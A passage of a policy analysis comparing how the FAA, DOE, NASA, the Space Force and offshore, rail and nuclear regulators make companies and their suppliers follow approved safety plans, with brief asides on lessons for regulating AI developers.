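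Boeing's *Strengthening Safety & Quality* lists six indicators that the company monitors: employee proficiency, hours spent reworking defective parts from suppliers and Boeing's own fabrication plants, parts shortages, rework hours in final assembly, unfinished jobs when an aircraft leaves the factory, and defects found just before delivery. Each has limits that trigger corrective action. Senior FAA officials met Boeing weekly to discuss the figures and held a broader review each month. Inspectors commented directly on proposed changes.

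The FAA's timeline lists the plan as received in May 2024, and neither the timeline nor Whitaker's testimony mentions a formal approval. Boeing could start work on improvements without one, but the FAA had halted any expansion of 737 MAX production in January, which in practice meant a cap of 38 aircraft a month. Catchpole and Shepardson (2026), in *Boeing focused on production, not new orders at Farnborough Airshow*, call the cap unprecedented.

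### What the plan asked of suppliers

Whitaker told Boeing to connect its safety management system to its quality system so that it would apply the same rigour to its suppliers. Much of the attention went to Spirit AeroSystems, which built 737 fuselages in Wichita, Kansas, and had repaired some of its own defects inside Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington. The FAA increased its inspections at both sites.

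Boeing moved its fuselage inspection from Renton to Wichita. It reported in a 2024 securities filing that it had almost three times as many inspectors at Spirit as before January. Rosenblatt reported in the Seattle Times that the two companies took five weeks to set up a checkpoint at the end of Spirit's production line, where teams could review seven fuselages at once. Spirit could then repair a fuselage before shipping it, so fewer repairs would interrupt final assembly.

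Boeing later bought back Spirit, whose Wichita business it had sold in 2005. After two decades of outsourcing, this replaced a purchase contract with ordinary management control. A company can do this with one important supplier but hardly with thousands. In AVweb's *Boeing Reports Supply Chain Quality Improvements*, a Boeing executive said the time needed to resolve supply-chain problems had fallen by about 40% since 2024.

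### Production and quality by late 2026

The FAA allowed Boeing to go from 38 to 42 aircraft a month in October 2025 and supported a further increase to 47 in May 2026. Reports differ on whether a formal cap still existed by then. AviationPros' *FAA Approves Boeing's Next Max Production Increase, CEO Ortberg Says* says the FAA lifted it in October, while The Spokesman-Review described output as still capped at 42. Boeing tested its production system at the 47-a-month rate, then went through an FAA "capstone review" before making the increase.

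Boeing had difficulty reliably building the 47 aircraft a month it was permitted to build. In October 2026 Ortberg said that stabilizing at that rate was taking longer than expected and would continue into 2027, according to CAPA's *Boeing targeting ramp up to 52 737 MAXs per month in 2027* (2026). Boeing had built fewer than 38 a month for much of the first year of the cap, partly because of a strike. The cap was therefore often not what limited production, and its effect on quality is hard to separate from the effect of building fewer aircraft.

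Boeing reports 40% fewer defects in 737 fuselage assembly than in 2025, and half as much unfinished work on 737s leaving the factory as in March 2024. It measured these figures from different dates and published them without the underlying counts. March 2024 was two months after the accident, when the factory was in an unusually bad state.

The FAA has somewhat better evidence on the narrower question of whether Boeing's staff apply similar standards to its own when issuing airworthiness certificates. It had taken away Boeing's authority to issue them for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. From September 2025, the FAA and Boeing issued certificates in alternate weeks. The FAA (2026) found comparable production quality in the aircraft whichever side issued the certificates, and returned the whole task to Boeing from 20 July 2026. This suggests that the standards were similar, but it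 does not show how much the 2024 plan improved the aircraft.

By late November, the FAA had added the 737 to the production certificate for Boeing's factory in Everett, Washington, where the company had set up a new assembly line. Johnsson and Ostrower (2026), in *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle*, reported from unnamed sources that Boeing still could not deliver aircraft from the line until it completed an FAA audit.

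### Why Boeing complied

Fines explain little of why aircraft makers comply. Fortune (2025) reported that the FAA sought $3.1 million from Boeing for alleged violations between September 2023 and February 2024, including the events around the door plug. That is a small fraction of the price of one 737. Holding up a month's deliveries costs Boeing far more, because airlines pay a large part of the price on delivery.

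The FAA had issued the MAX's airworthiness certificates itself since 2019, so it could stop deliveries one aircraft at a time. Federal law also lets it put terms in a production certificate in the interest of safety. But neither the FAA's timeline nor Whitaker's testimony cites a specific rule for the cap, and a court might have asked for one. Mach Mining took its dispute over a ventilation plan to court, but Boeing had more to lose by going to court because it still needed the FAA to certify two new models, approve a new production line and renew its authority to certify its own work. A company that keeps needing a regulator's permission has good reason to accept a demand even when the regulator's power to make it is unclear. This makes the FAA effective, but it also leaves the limits of its authority untested.

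The legal basis for binding aircraft makers is the certificate, backed by a statutory ban on flying without one. The maker does not need to have a contract with the FAA. Boeing sells a great deal to the US military, but the FAA did not use those contracts, and the same certificate rules apply to a maker that sells only to private airlines. Proposals to copy aircraft certification for AI would need some equivalent ban.

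## What does a government customer or landlord add?

The US Department of Energy (DOE), unlike the FAA, gets much of its power over safety from being the customer. It owns nuclear weapons plants, research laboratories and contaminated sites from the Cold War, and pays private companies to run most of them. Each of those companies answers to the DOE as regulator, customer and landlord.

### Approval before work at DOE sites

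The Department of Energy (DOE) issued its worker safety rule, Part 851 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, in 2006. Congress ordered the rule in 2002 for contractors that the government indemnifies, according to DOE's notice of proposed changes, *Worker Safety and Health Requirements To Support Reform of Nuclear Reactor Testing* (2026). The government has agreed to cover claims against these contractors for a nuclear accident.

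Under the eCFR's *Worker Safety and Health Program* (2006), the contractor submits a safety plan, called a worker safety and health program, to the head of the local DOE office, explaining how it will meet the rule's standards for the hazards of its work. The plan must cover whichever of ten areas apply, from electrical safety to explosives. If the workers have a union, the contractor must notify the union of the plan and, on request, bargain over how to carry out the rule. No work may take place at a workplace without an approved plan.

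The local office has 90 days to decide. If it misses the deadline, the plan counts as approved, whereas an airport would have to keep waiting for its approval letter. The DOE can direct changes to the plan later if they are consistent with the rule. Each year, the contractor must submit either an update or a letter stating that the plan needs no changes.

The rule requires contractors to follow their own plans, which avoids the argument the Kentucky coal operator made in the 1970s. The Secretary of Energy can also order a contractor to stop work immediately. The contractor may ask the Secretary to withdraw the order but must obey it in the meantime.

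### The same duties in the contract

The DOE repeats many of these duties in a contract clause, *Integration of environment, safety, and health into work planning and execution* (2000). The clause covers the public and the environment as well as workers. The contractor must document how it will define the work, analyse the hazards, set controls, keep to them and learn from the results. It must submit this description for review and approval to the contracting officer, who manages the contract for the government. The contracting officer sets dates for submitting, discussing and revising the description, so the contract provides for comment on the draft.

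The contractor and the DOE must also agree on the conditions for starting and carrying out operations, and these become binding contract terms. If the contractor leaves a breach unresolved, or causes substantial harm or imminent danger, the contracting officer can stop the work. The contractor gets no extra time, fee or damages for the stoppage. This is harsher than the standard federal stop-work clause, which generally lets a contractor claim for added cost and delay.

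The contractor remains responsible no matter who performs the work, and must include the safety requirements in subcontracts at any tier as far as needed to ensure compliance. For complex or hazardous work on a DOE site, it must put substantially the same clause into the subcontract, including the right to stop work. It may excuse a subcontractor from writing a separate safety system. That seems sensible for a small firm hired to reline one tank, because the firm would probably just copy another plan.

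Regulation also binds the subcontractors directly, as it does with airline repair stations. Part 851 defines a contractor to include a subcontractor at any tier that does DOE work on a DOE site, so the department can penalize a company it has no contract with.

### Two subcontractors and their penalties

On 14 July 2023, a subcontractor's employee was helping to move a load on a construction site at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. The operator of a telehandler, a forklift with an extending arm, tilted the forks downward, and a 585-pound lifting attachment slid off and pinned the employee. He fractured his ankle and pelvis and missed 188 days of work, according to the Department of Energy's *Preliminary Notice of Violation, BESCO Engert, LLC* (2025).

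UT-Battelle, which runs the laboratory, had hired Whiting-Turner as general contractor, and Whiting-Turner had hired his employer, Engert. UT-Battelle's approved plan covered subcontractors and required them to pass its duties down to their own subcontractors. Whiting-Turner's site plan required each subcontractor to analyse the hazards of its own task.

The Department of Energy (DOE) issued its *Final Notice of Violation* (2026) to Engert on 26 August 2026, more than three years after the accident. It found breaches of the federal rule, the approved plan and Engert's own safety manual. Engert called the accident an isolated operational error, but the DOE rejected this, citing poor hazard analysis, missing training, uninspected equipment and improper rigging. It halved the base penalty from $118,000 to $59,000 because Engert had corrected the problems promptly.

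Flow-down can also pass on a mistake. In March 2023 a worker for another subcontractor, Omni Services, spilled adhesive containing about 85% toluene inside a tank at a uranium facility near Paducah, Kentucky. A colleague noticed he was unsteady and unresponsive, and rescuers got him out. The company running the plant had told Omni to follow its respirator programme, which included air-filtering masks, but its checklist for the job required Omni to follow the adhesive's safety data sheet, which called for a separate air supply in a confined space.

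The Department of Energy's *Final Notice of Violation* (2026) to Omni cites the subcontractor for the wrong mask and for failing to connect a ventilation hose. It also cites Omni for not ensuring that the plant operator tested the air, although the entry permit gave that task to the operator. Omni's penalty was $29,500, although the notice describes it as $121,000 less 75%, which would be $30,250. The Department of Energy's *Preliminary Notices of Violation, Mid-America Conversion Services, LLC, and Omni Services, Inc* (2025) also cites the operator, so the department did not hold only the smaller company responsible.

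### Cutting the fee or imposing a fine

The DOE can fine an indemnified contractor, or any of its subcontractors or suppliers, up to $121,876 for each violation of Part 851. Each day of a continuing violation counts separately. The DOE can instead reduce the contractor's fee under a contract clause. The statute bars it from doing both for the same violation, and the department's procurement rule, *Worker safety and health*, repeats that limit.

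A fee cut can be much larger than the fines on Engert and Omni. After a worker lost parts of two fingers in 2021 at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, an underground nuclear waste repository in New Mexico, the DOE deducted about $890,000 from the main contractor's fee, according to ExchangeMonitor's *WIPP prime gets $890K fee deduction after workplace accident results in amputation* (2022). The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the DOE's nuclear weapons agency, also relied on a fee cut in a case under separate nuclear safety rules. NNSA (2024) calculated a base penalty of $1,020,000 but proposed no fine because its local office had already withheld $1,056,544.

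The DOE can apply the fee clause only to a company it pays directly, so the department's own way of penalizing a subcontractor is a fine.

### When the customer is in a hurry

A customer wants the work finished, which can conflict with its role as safety reviewer. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Energy (DOE) to approve advanced reactors faster, with a goal of starting three test reactors by 4 July 2026. In January 2026 DOE proposed to stop individually approving worker safety plans for contractors under its Office of Nuclear Energy. It would rely on its normal oversight instead, and its enforcement staff would have to consult the local office before acting.

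The department argues that contractors would spend less on paperwork and more on safety. Its best example is an exposure standard that calls for special hand protection, such as warm air jets, when people do fine work with bare hands for more than 10 to 20 minutes below 60.8°F (16°C). Those conditions are almost everyday at Idaho National Laboratory. This is a fair reason to change the standard, but it has little bearing on whether an official should read the plan before work starts.

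In the Department of Energy's *Approval of a permanent variance from certain requirements in Title 10 CFR* (2026), a set of internal memoranda, officials recommended applying the proposed section before the rule change took effect. That seems hard to justify, because the existing rule defines a variance as an exception to part of a safety standard, meaning one that addresses a workplace hazard, and the duty to get a plan approved is a procedure rather than a standard of that kind.

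The proposal would also extend Part 851 to DOE-authorized work on private land. A reactor developer's contract with the department would be enough to make the rule apply to the part of its site used for that work, but not to the rest. The version in force on 13 July 2026 still limited DOE sites to places the department owns, leases or controls.

### NASA makes the plan part of the bid

NASA's clause 1852.223-73, *Safety and health plan* (2015), requires a company to submit a detailed safety plan with its proposal. The plan must cover subcontractors' employees when any of their work takes place at a federally controlled facility. NASA uses the clause in larger procurements where it will consider the plan when choosing a contractor.

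The full text in PocketLaw's *Safety and health plan* (2015) provides that the contracting officer approves the plan and the approved version becomes part of the contract. This is the simplest form of incorporation by reference, because the plan is finished before anyone signs. NASA also has more leverage at this stage than later, because a bidder with a weak plan can lose the job to a competitor.

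A separate clause covers safety during the work and accident reporting. NASA (2015) revised it partly to specify the government's remedies against a contractor that fails to maintain an effective safety programme.

### From termination to the False Claims Act

A government customer can end a contract when the contractor defaults. Under a fixed-price contract, the contractor may then have to pay the extra cost of hiring a replacement. Federal contracts also generally let the government terminate for its own convenience, though it must pay for work already done. The threat of termination is most credible when another company could take over quickly. A construction firm is easier to replace than the operator of a national laboratory with thousands of employees.

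Debarment, or exclusion from future contracts, reaches further because it normally applies across the federal executive branch. It generally lasts no more than three years. Federal rules allow agencies to use it to protect the government's interests but not to punish, so a single breach of a safety plan would rarely justify it. A serious or repeated failure to perform could. (Exclusion from defence work, by another legal route, is also an issue in the Pentagon's dispute with the AI developer Anthropic.)

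The False Claims Act lets the government recover three times its losses, plus a penalty for each claim, from anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for payment. A private person with inside knowledge can bring the case on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money. This matters for safety plans because a contractor's employees may know about a breach that the customer has missed.

*Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016) arose after a teenage girl died of a seizure following treatment at a Massachusetts clinic where most of the staff who treated her lacked the required licences. The clinic had billed Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, using codes for particular services and types of staff. The Supreme Court held that a claim for payment can be false if it makes specific representations about the service that become misleading half-truths because it omits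 a breach of an important requirement.

The breach must be material, meaning roughly that it would be likely to affect the decision to pay. A breach can be material even if the requirement is not labelled a condition of payment, and the label alone does not make a breach material. If the government pays a claim in full while knowing about the breach, that is strong evidence that the breach was not material.

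A contractor would clearly risk liability if it billed for work "performed in accordance with the approved safety plan" while knowing that its staff had ignored the plan. Liability would be harder to establish if the invoice simply billed for a finished wall, and if the wall was sound, the amount of the loss would also be hard to prove. *Escobar* gives customers a reason to object early, because an agency that tolerates breaches for months while paying every bill will struggle to argue later that the plan was essential.

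### Private rockets on government ranges

The US Space Force owns the country's two busiest launch ranges, at Cape Canaveral in Florida and Vandenberg in California. Private companies launch from both, often carrying satellites for private customers. The government still controls access to the site, the airspace arrangements and much of the safety equipment for those launches, even though it isn't buying them.

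An explosion could injure the range's staff or damage a neighbouring pad. In September 2016 a SpaceX rocket exploded at Cape Canaveral during preparations for a routine engine test, destroying an Israeli company's communications satellite.

The Space Force's range safety manual, 91-710, sets requirements for companies that use the ranges. Early in a programme, the company and the range's safety office decide which provisions apply. The company can propose another method if it can show an equivalent level of safety, or ask for a waiver if it cannot. This process, called tailoring, produces an edition of the requirements for that particular rocket or satellite.

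The company also writes a safety package describing its hazardous systems, such as propellant tanks, explosive bolts and batteries, and the tests that show they are safe. It submits drafts as the design develops, and the range's engineers comment on them. The final version is due before the hardware arrives. A satellite maker must supply this information for its spacecraft, even though its contract is with the launch company.

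Tailoring gives both sides more room to negotiate than the FAA's review of airport plans does. The range can accept a method that its manual doesn't cover, and a company can have a requirement removed if it makes no sense for its vehicle. Companies accept the process because few places have both a clear path over the ocean and the necessary pads and tracking equipment. The DOE is in a similar position when it leases federal land for AI data centres.

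A company with enough money can leave a government landlord and use its own site. SpaceX launches its Starship rocket from its own site in south Texas, where it needs an FAA licence but not the Space Force's permission to enter a range. The government still has control over public safety there through the licence, but that control comes from a statute, not from owning the land.

### Powers that depend on buying or hosting

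Suppose a company works on its own land, sells only to private customers and takes no public money. The government then loses the following powers:

- Cutting the fee or ending the contract, because there is neither.
- Debarment, except as a threat to a company that hopes to sell to government later.
- The False Claims Act, because the company submits no claims for public money. An airport that lies about its safety plan to obtain a federal grant could still be liable.
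- Stopping work under a contract clause, and dictating the terms of subcontracts as a party to the main contract.
- Refusing access to the site, and with it the chance to negotiate tailored requirements as the price of entry.
- The DOE's fines under Part 851. They look like an ordinary regulator's power, but the rule applies only to the department's contractors and their subcontractors at DOE sites, and the fines only to companies under the nuclear indemnity.

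Ordinary workplace safety law would still apply to most private employers. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration can inspect and fine them, but it generally does not approve a company's safety plan before work begins.

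## How are offshore, rail and nuclear power operators bound?

Offshore oil platforms, railways and nuclear power plants are exceptions because regulations made under statute require their operators to write safety plans, whoever buys the oil, the freight service or the electricity. Oil companies also need a lease or licence to drill, because government controls the seabed, so they are still partly in the position of a tenant. The large American freight railroads mostly own their track, so rail is the clearest example of a binding plan that rests on statute alone.

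### The design notification for British platforms

A company that wants to produce oil or gas from a new platform in British waters must send the regulator two documents. The first, a design notification, describes the platform while its design can still change. The second, a safety case, must later show that the company has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident and will control the risks. Both duties are in *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*. The Health and Safety Executive and the Secretary of State jointly act as the regulator, under the name Offshore Major Accident Regulator, according to Oil and Gas UK Environmental Legislation's *Environmental Component of the Safety Case*.

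The operator must send the design notification early enough to address the regulator's concerns in both the design and the safety case. The regulator has up to three months to raise concerns, and it must either comment or state that it has no comments. The operator must also send the notification before the field development plan, which supports the company's application for consent to produce. At US airports, the FAA encourages an early draft but does not require one.

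Britain's offshore and nuclear regulators can object to the design of a platform or reactor before construction starts. If the drawings for a platform put the crew's cabins beside the gas compressors, the company can still move the cabins. Once the platform is built, the company will probably propose a thicker wall between them instead.

The operator must take the comments into account in the safety case but does not have to follow them. However, the same regulator later decides whether to accept the safety case, so an operator that rejects a comment needs a good reason. In the meantime, the regulator can demand any document it considers relevant to the safety case, giving the operator at least 14 days to produce it.

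An independent verifier also examines the platform's critical parts, meaning those whose failure could cause a major accident or whose purpose is to prevent one. The verifier may not check anything it has been responsible for. The operator draws up the verification scheme with the verifier before completing the design, and must record any reservation the verifier expresses. The operator can overrule the verifier, but the reservation stays on file, and the operator must consider it before declaring its list of critical parts suitable.

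### Acceptance of the safety case

The operator must normally submit the safety case at least six months before the platform starts operating. The owner of a mobile drilling rig must submit one at least three months before moving the rig to work in British waters. Neither the platform nor the rig may operate in those waters until the regulator accepts its safety case, even if the decision is late.

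For an individual well, by contrast, the company must notify the regulator at least 21 days before it starts drilling, and may go ahead unless the regulator objects. This is close to deemed approval. Although a busy regulator could miss an unsafe well, the rule seems a reasonable use of limited staff, because an independent examiner must already have reviewed the well and the rig or platform needs its own accepted safety case.

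An accepted safety case is enforceable in its own right. The operator must ensure that people follow the procedures in it that may affect safety or the environment, and failing to do so is a criminal offence. The operator has a defence if, in an emergency, following a procedure would have been worse for safety and there was no time to revise it. Without that defence, a manager facing a fire might hesitate to depart from a procedure that would increase the danger.

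The operator must review the safety case at least every five years and get the regulator's acceptance for any material change. The regulator can order revisions, but it must explain why each one is necessary and allow at least 28 days. If the regulator does not accept the revisions, it can suspend the safety case, and the platform must stop operating. This power, like the FAA's control over Boeing's deliveries, probably worries companies more than a fine does.

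### British offshore contractors

Contractors do much of the work offshore. The British regulations require the operator to demonstrate in its safety case that it manages its arrangements with contractors and subcontractors satisfactorily, but they do not prescribe a contract clause. The regulator can refuse the safety case if it finds those arrangements too weak, even though it is not a party to the contracts.

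Contractors can also face criminal charges. An operator charged with departing from its safety case has a defence if it proves that it took all reasonable precautions and that someone else broke a duty to cooperate under related regulations. A similar defence covers failures in the schemes for checking wells and critical equipment. An operator that wants to blame an outsider for such a failure must ordinarily give the prosecutor, before the hearing, any information it has identifying the outsider. The prosecutor can then charge that person or company with the offence.

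A contractor can therefore be convicted even though it has no contract with the state. The defence also gives the operator a reason to write clear contracts and keep inspection records, since it will need them to prove it took precautions.

The regulations also bind the licence holder. It must ensure that any operator it appoints can do the job, and must take all reasonable steps to see that the operator carries out its duties.

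### American offshore contracts, without approval of the plan

In US waters the operator writes a safety and environmental management programme. The eCFR's *Safety and Environmental Management Systems (SEMS)* lists its 17 elements, from hazard analysis to emergency response. The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), part of the Interior Department, can ask to see the programme, but the rule has no approval step. Operators still need permits for individual wells. The rule dates from 2010, the year of the Deepwater Horizon blowout.

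The American rule is more explicit than the British one about contracts. Before a contractor starts work at a facility, the operator and the contractor must agree in writing on the contractor's safety and environmental policies and practices. The operator must evaluate the contractor's safety record when choosing it, ensure that it has its own written safe work practices, and verify that it follows the operator's programme. The contractor can adopt parts of that programme instead of writing all of its own practices. Companies that provide cleaning, catering, laundry and similar services are exempt.

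BSEE's rule requires the operator and contractor to make an agreement that BSEE does not sign. BSEE leaves the terms mostly to the two companies and asks only that the policies be "appropriate". An operator could demand detailed procedures and the right to dismiss a contractor who ignores them, or it could sign a page of generalities. BSEE might not find out how strict the agreement is until an audit or an accident.

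In the 2010 notice of the final rule, the government said it wanted to hold the operator accountable for ensuring that all contractors and subcontractors had policies supporting the operator's programme. But the rule does not expressly require a contractor to make a similar agreement with its own subcontractors, so an operator that wants the duties to reach them has to write that into its contract with the contractor.

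The operator's procedures must give everyone on the facility, including contract workers, the authority to stop work that creates an imminent danger, without fear of reprisal. A subcontractor's welder, for example, can halt a dangerous job even if the subcontractor would prefer to finish it. Only the person with final authority over the facility can decide that the danger has passed, and the decision to resume work must be documented.

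BSEE comments on the programme mostly after it is in use. An independent audit firm must audit the programme within two years of its introduction and every three years after that. The audit team's leader must not be affiliated with the operator, but the operator's staff can fill other places on the team. The operator sends BSEE its audit plan at least 30 days before the audit, and BSEE can change which facilities the auditors will visit.

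The operator then has 60 days to submit the audit report and a plan for correcting any deficiencies. BSEE tells the operator if that plan is too slow or fails to address the findings. The rule requires an audit in every year of exploratory drilling in the Arctic, and BSEE can order a shutdown there if the corrections are unsatisfactory. Elsewhere the rule provides for citations, civil penalties, and proceedings to put an operator on probation or disqualify it.

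### Approval of train control systems

Positive Train Control (PTC) automatically slows or stops a train when the crew does not. Congress made it compulsory on many US lines. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA, 2022) requires it to prevent collisions between trains, derailments caused by speeding, entry into work zones, and movement through a switch left in the wrong position.

The railroad that controls the track writes the plans, sometimes jointly with other railroads or the system's supplier. The requirements are in the eCFR's *Rules, Standards, and Instructions Governing the Installation, Inspection, Maintenance, and Repair*. An implementation plan sets out which lines and trains will get the system and in what order. The FRA must approve or disapprove it within 90 days and list any deficiencies. The railroad then has 30 days to correct them.

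A development plan describes the system's design, functions and target level of safety. The FRA can object to the design before the railroad submits evidence about the finished system. If the FRA is satisfied, it can issue a numbered Type Approval that other railroads can reuse. A railroad that reuses one must show that its supplier has an acceptable quality control system, including a process for promptly reporting failures and newly discovered hazards to every railroad using the product.

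The safety plan covers the system as built. It must include a hazard log, a risk assessment, the measures against each hazard, test results, and procedures for training and maintenance. The standard of proof depends on the design. A system that is added to existing signals and is not fail-safe must reduce the risk of the accidents that positive train control (PTC) is meant to prevent by at least 80%. For a system that replaces the existing signals, the railroad must establish with a high degree of confidence that it has addressed every new hazard the system introduces.

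If the FRA approves the safety plan, it certifies the system. The railroad needs that certification before it can put a required PTC system into service, and it must then follow the plan. The FRA can attach conditions or reopen its decision later, for instance if accidents cast doubt on the original safety analysis. It can also revoke the certification and order the railroad to stop operating on lines where the law requires PTC.

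The FRA aims to decide on a development plan within 60 days and a safety plan within 180. If it is late, it must explain why and tell the railroad when it expects to decide, which is a useful alternative to deemed approval. The FRA also puts the plans in a public docket, though railroads can ask it to withhold sensitive parts, and it may consider comments from outsiders. Aircraft certification plans generally stay confidential.

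### Software suppliers to railroads

Railroads buy most PTC technology from outside companies, and one defect can affect every railroad that uses the same software. Section 236.1023 of the rules therefore requires each railroad to specify in its safety plan all contractual arrangements under which it and its hardware and software suppliers must immediately notify each other of safety-critical software failures and changes. The railroad must also keep a list of suppliers and give them its procedures for responding to a failure.

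The wording requires the railroad to describe its contracts but doesn't directly order it to sign particular ones. This probably makes little difference in practice, because a railroad with no such contracts would have nothing to put under a required heading, and the FRA could refuse to approve the plan.

The same section imposes duties on the suppliers themselves. A supplier that hears of a safety-critical failure from one railroad must promptly notify every other railroad using the product. It must explain the circumstances and recommend what to do until it finds the cause. If the supplier itself discovers a safety-relevant defect or new hazard, it must notify the FRA within 15 days.

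These duties apply regardless of the contract. A supplier that breaks them can face a civil penalty, because the rule extends penalties to manufacturers of railroad equipment and independent contractors that provide goods or services to a railroad. The FRA can penalize individual employees only for wilful violations. It also has a right of reasonable access to inspect the records and facilities used to design and manufacture a system, and to interview staff, even if the purchase contract has no access clause.

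In February 2024 the FRA received an updated notice about a defect in the onboard software of the Interoperable Electronic Train Management System, a PTC system. Laboratory testing had shown that the software might fail to enforce a speed restriction in an unusual sequence of events. The defect had not appeared on a working railway, and the FRA considered the risk low.

The supplier recommended that crews avoid manually changing the train's direction setting on or next to a switch. If they had to, it recommended cutting out the PTC system and restarting it with the correct direction. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) sent these recommendations to the whole industry within a week, in *Safety Bulletin 2024-02* (2024), while work on a permanent fix continued. Reporting worked as intended here, but the FRA did not identify who had sent the notice, so the case is weak evidence that the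 supplier's legal duty led to the report.

Software also changes after approval. A railroad that wants to modify a safety-critical element of a certified system must revise its safety plan, send the FRA a summary and any release notes, and have a qualified representative verify that the new version is at least as safe. The FRA must decide within 45 days, and the railroad may not make the change until the FRA approves it. In an emergency, the FRA can let the change proceed sooner. Railroads with the same type of system can apply jointly, so the FRA does not have to review the same update several times.

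### Quality terms in nuclear purchase contracts

A company that applies for a licence to build or operate a US nuclear power plant must describe its quality assurance programme to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). NRC staff review the description with the rest of the application and send written questions, which the company answers before the NRC decides on the licence. If the company later wants to weaken the programme, it must submit the change to the NRC before making it, although under NRC rules a change has long counted as accepted if the agency does not reply within 60 days.

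Appendix B to Part 50 of the NRC's regulations sets 18 criteria for a company's quality assurance programme, covering matters such as design, testing, inspection and records. Under one of them, the company must ensure that its purchase documents include or refer to the regulatory and design requirements needed for adequate quality. Where necessary, these documents must also require contractors and subcontractors to have their own quality assurance programmes.

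The NRC applies nearly the same requirement to packages that carry radioactive material. The eCFR's *Procurement document control* covers goods and services bought by the licensee or "by its contractors or subcontractors". This is full flow-down because it includes purchases by companies with which the licensee may have no contract.

Appendix B also requires the licensee to check what it buys, for example by evaluating suppliers and inspecting goods when they arrive. The licensee may delegate the work of the quality programme to a contractor, but it remains responsible for the programme.

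In 2026 the NRC proposed letting licensees use a new, internationally aligned quality assurance standard. The proposal appears to be part of a package of 17 changes, which Power Magazine described as the NRC's most visible step so far under a presidential order to revise its rules. The new standard might make it easier to buy from suppliers that serve other industries, but licensees would still need a way to pass its requirements on to those suppliers.

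### The supplier's duty to report nuclear defects

The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 places a separate duty on the directors and responsible officers of firms that build, own or operate nuclear facilities or supply their components. They must notify the NRC immediately if they obtain information reasonably indicating a defect that could create a substantial safety hazard, unless they actually know that someone has already adequately notified it. The NRC implements this duty through Part 21, published in the eCFR as *Reporting of Defects and Noncompliance*.

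Suppose a manufacturer discovers that the bolts in pumps it delivered to a nuclear plant are weaker than the contract specified. Under Part 21, this is a deviation, meaning a departure from the technical requirements in a purchase document. The manufacturer must evaluate whether the weak bolts could create a substantial safety hazard, normally within 60 days of discovering them. If they could, it must report the defect. If it needs more time to evaluate them, it must send the NRC an interim report that includes the date it expects to finish.

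If the bolts are weaker than the contract requires, the statute determines what the manufacturer must do. The plant's owner can waive its claim under the contract, but it cannot waive the manufacturer's duty to report. Under the 1974 Act, a director or officer who knowingly and consciously fails to give notice is personally subject to a civil penalty.

The duty covers services as well as hardware. A consulting firm that does safety-related design or analysis associated with a component can be bound in the same way as the component's manufacturer.

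The 60-day limit runs from discovery, which Part 21 defines as the completion of the documents that first identify the deviation. A firm that is slow to write up a bad test result therefore delays its own deadline. It must still evaluate the problem as soon as practicable, but that requirement is harder for an inspector to enforce than a date.

Part 21 also works partly through contracts. Since January 1978, the eCFR's *Procurement documents* has required companies subject to Part 21 to specify in their purchase documents for nuclear facilities and safety-related components that Part 21 applies, when it does. The clause serves as notice to the supplier of a duty the law already imposes. Suppliers must also post the rule and their reporting procedures at their premises, or at least a notice of where to find them, so that their staff know what to report.

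Part 21 exempts suppliers of ordinary commercial products, such as a manufacturer that sells the same valve to breweries and nuclear plants. Before a plant uses the valve for a safety function, the plant or another company must identify the characteristics that matter for that function and verify them through tests, inspections or surveys of the manufacturer. The NRC calls this process dedication, and whoever performs it takes on the duty to evaluate deviations and report defects. Without the exemption, some manufacturers would probably stop selling to nuclear plants because the orders would not justify the legal exposure.

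It is harder to tell how often the NRC punishes suppliers. The law firm Morgan Lewis counted 71 escalated NRC enforcement actions in 2025 and 73 in 2024, but those totals combine actions against plant owners and other licensees with actions against unlicensed companies and individuals.

### What the contract still has to do

The direct duties on rail and nuclear suppliers are fairly narrow, mainly requiring them to report defects, while technical specifications stay in contracts. This division makes sense because a regulator can write one reporting rule for thousands of companies, but only the buyer knows how strong a particular bolt needs to be. Contracts are also least reliable for reporting, because both the supplier and the buyer may prefer to keep a defect quiet if disclosing it would shut down a profitable plant.

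Contracts can also bind companies that the statute does not. Part 21 applies to suppliers doing business within the United States, so a foreign manufacturer with no business there may be bound only by its customer's contract terms.

| | UK offshore | US offshore | US rail | US nuclear power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the plan | The platform's operator or the rig's owner | The operator | The railroad that controls the track, sometimes with the supplier | The company applying for the licence |
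| When the regulator comments | Within three months of receiving the design notification, while the design can still change | Mainly after an audit, on the operator's plan for correcting deficiencies | On the development plan, then on the safety plan | During the licence review |
| What approval permits | Operating the platform or rig | The rule has no approval step for the programme | Putting a required PTC system into service | Building or operating the plant |
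| How duties reach contractors | The operator must show that it manages contractors satisfactorily; prosecutors can charge some contractors directly | The operator and contractor must document a safety agreement before work starts | The safety plan must specify supplier contracts on reporting failures; suppliers must also report directly to the FRA | Purchase documents must contain quality requirements; suppliers must also report defects directly to the NRC |
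| Penalty | Prosecution; suspension of the safety case, which stops operation | Civil penalties; probation or disqualification as an operator | Civil penalties for railroads and suppliers; loss of certification | Civil penalties, including for suppliers' directors; suspension or loss of the licence |

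## Does commenting on drafts help or compromise the regulator?

Most of the regulators described so far comment on a company's plan and later decide whether to approve it. Their comments should improve the plan, but could also make them less willing to reject it.

### The case for commenting

The simplest argument for commenting on drafts is that changes cost less before the company signs contracts or starts building, as with airport plans and offshore platforms. If the regulator discovers a defect late, it faces a hard choice between imposing the extra expense and accepting the defect. Reviewing only finished plans therefore doesn't guarantee the regulator's independence.

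Companies also want to know what the regulator will accept. British law, for instance, requires a nuclear operator to keep reducing risk until the cost of the next measure would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Engineers can argue for years about where that point lies, and investors may not want to pay for construction until the regulator has given some indication of what it will accept.

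The regulator learns about the technology at the same time. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the environmental regulators offer reactor companies a one-day meeting, then up to ten workshops, then a review of up to six documents. According to ONR's *Early regulatory engagement for new nuclear projects*, one purpose of the first meeting is for the regulators to understand the proposed technology. Without this early contact, an inspector might have to learn how an unfamiliar kind of valve works and judge it in the same review.

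ONR (2026) reported that five parties had used this service since 2024, and that four had applied for a fuller assessment or said they would. This is only mildly encouraging, because the regulators decide which companies go beyond the first day and favour projects that are likely to proceed, so the four might have applied anyway.

### The case against

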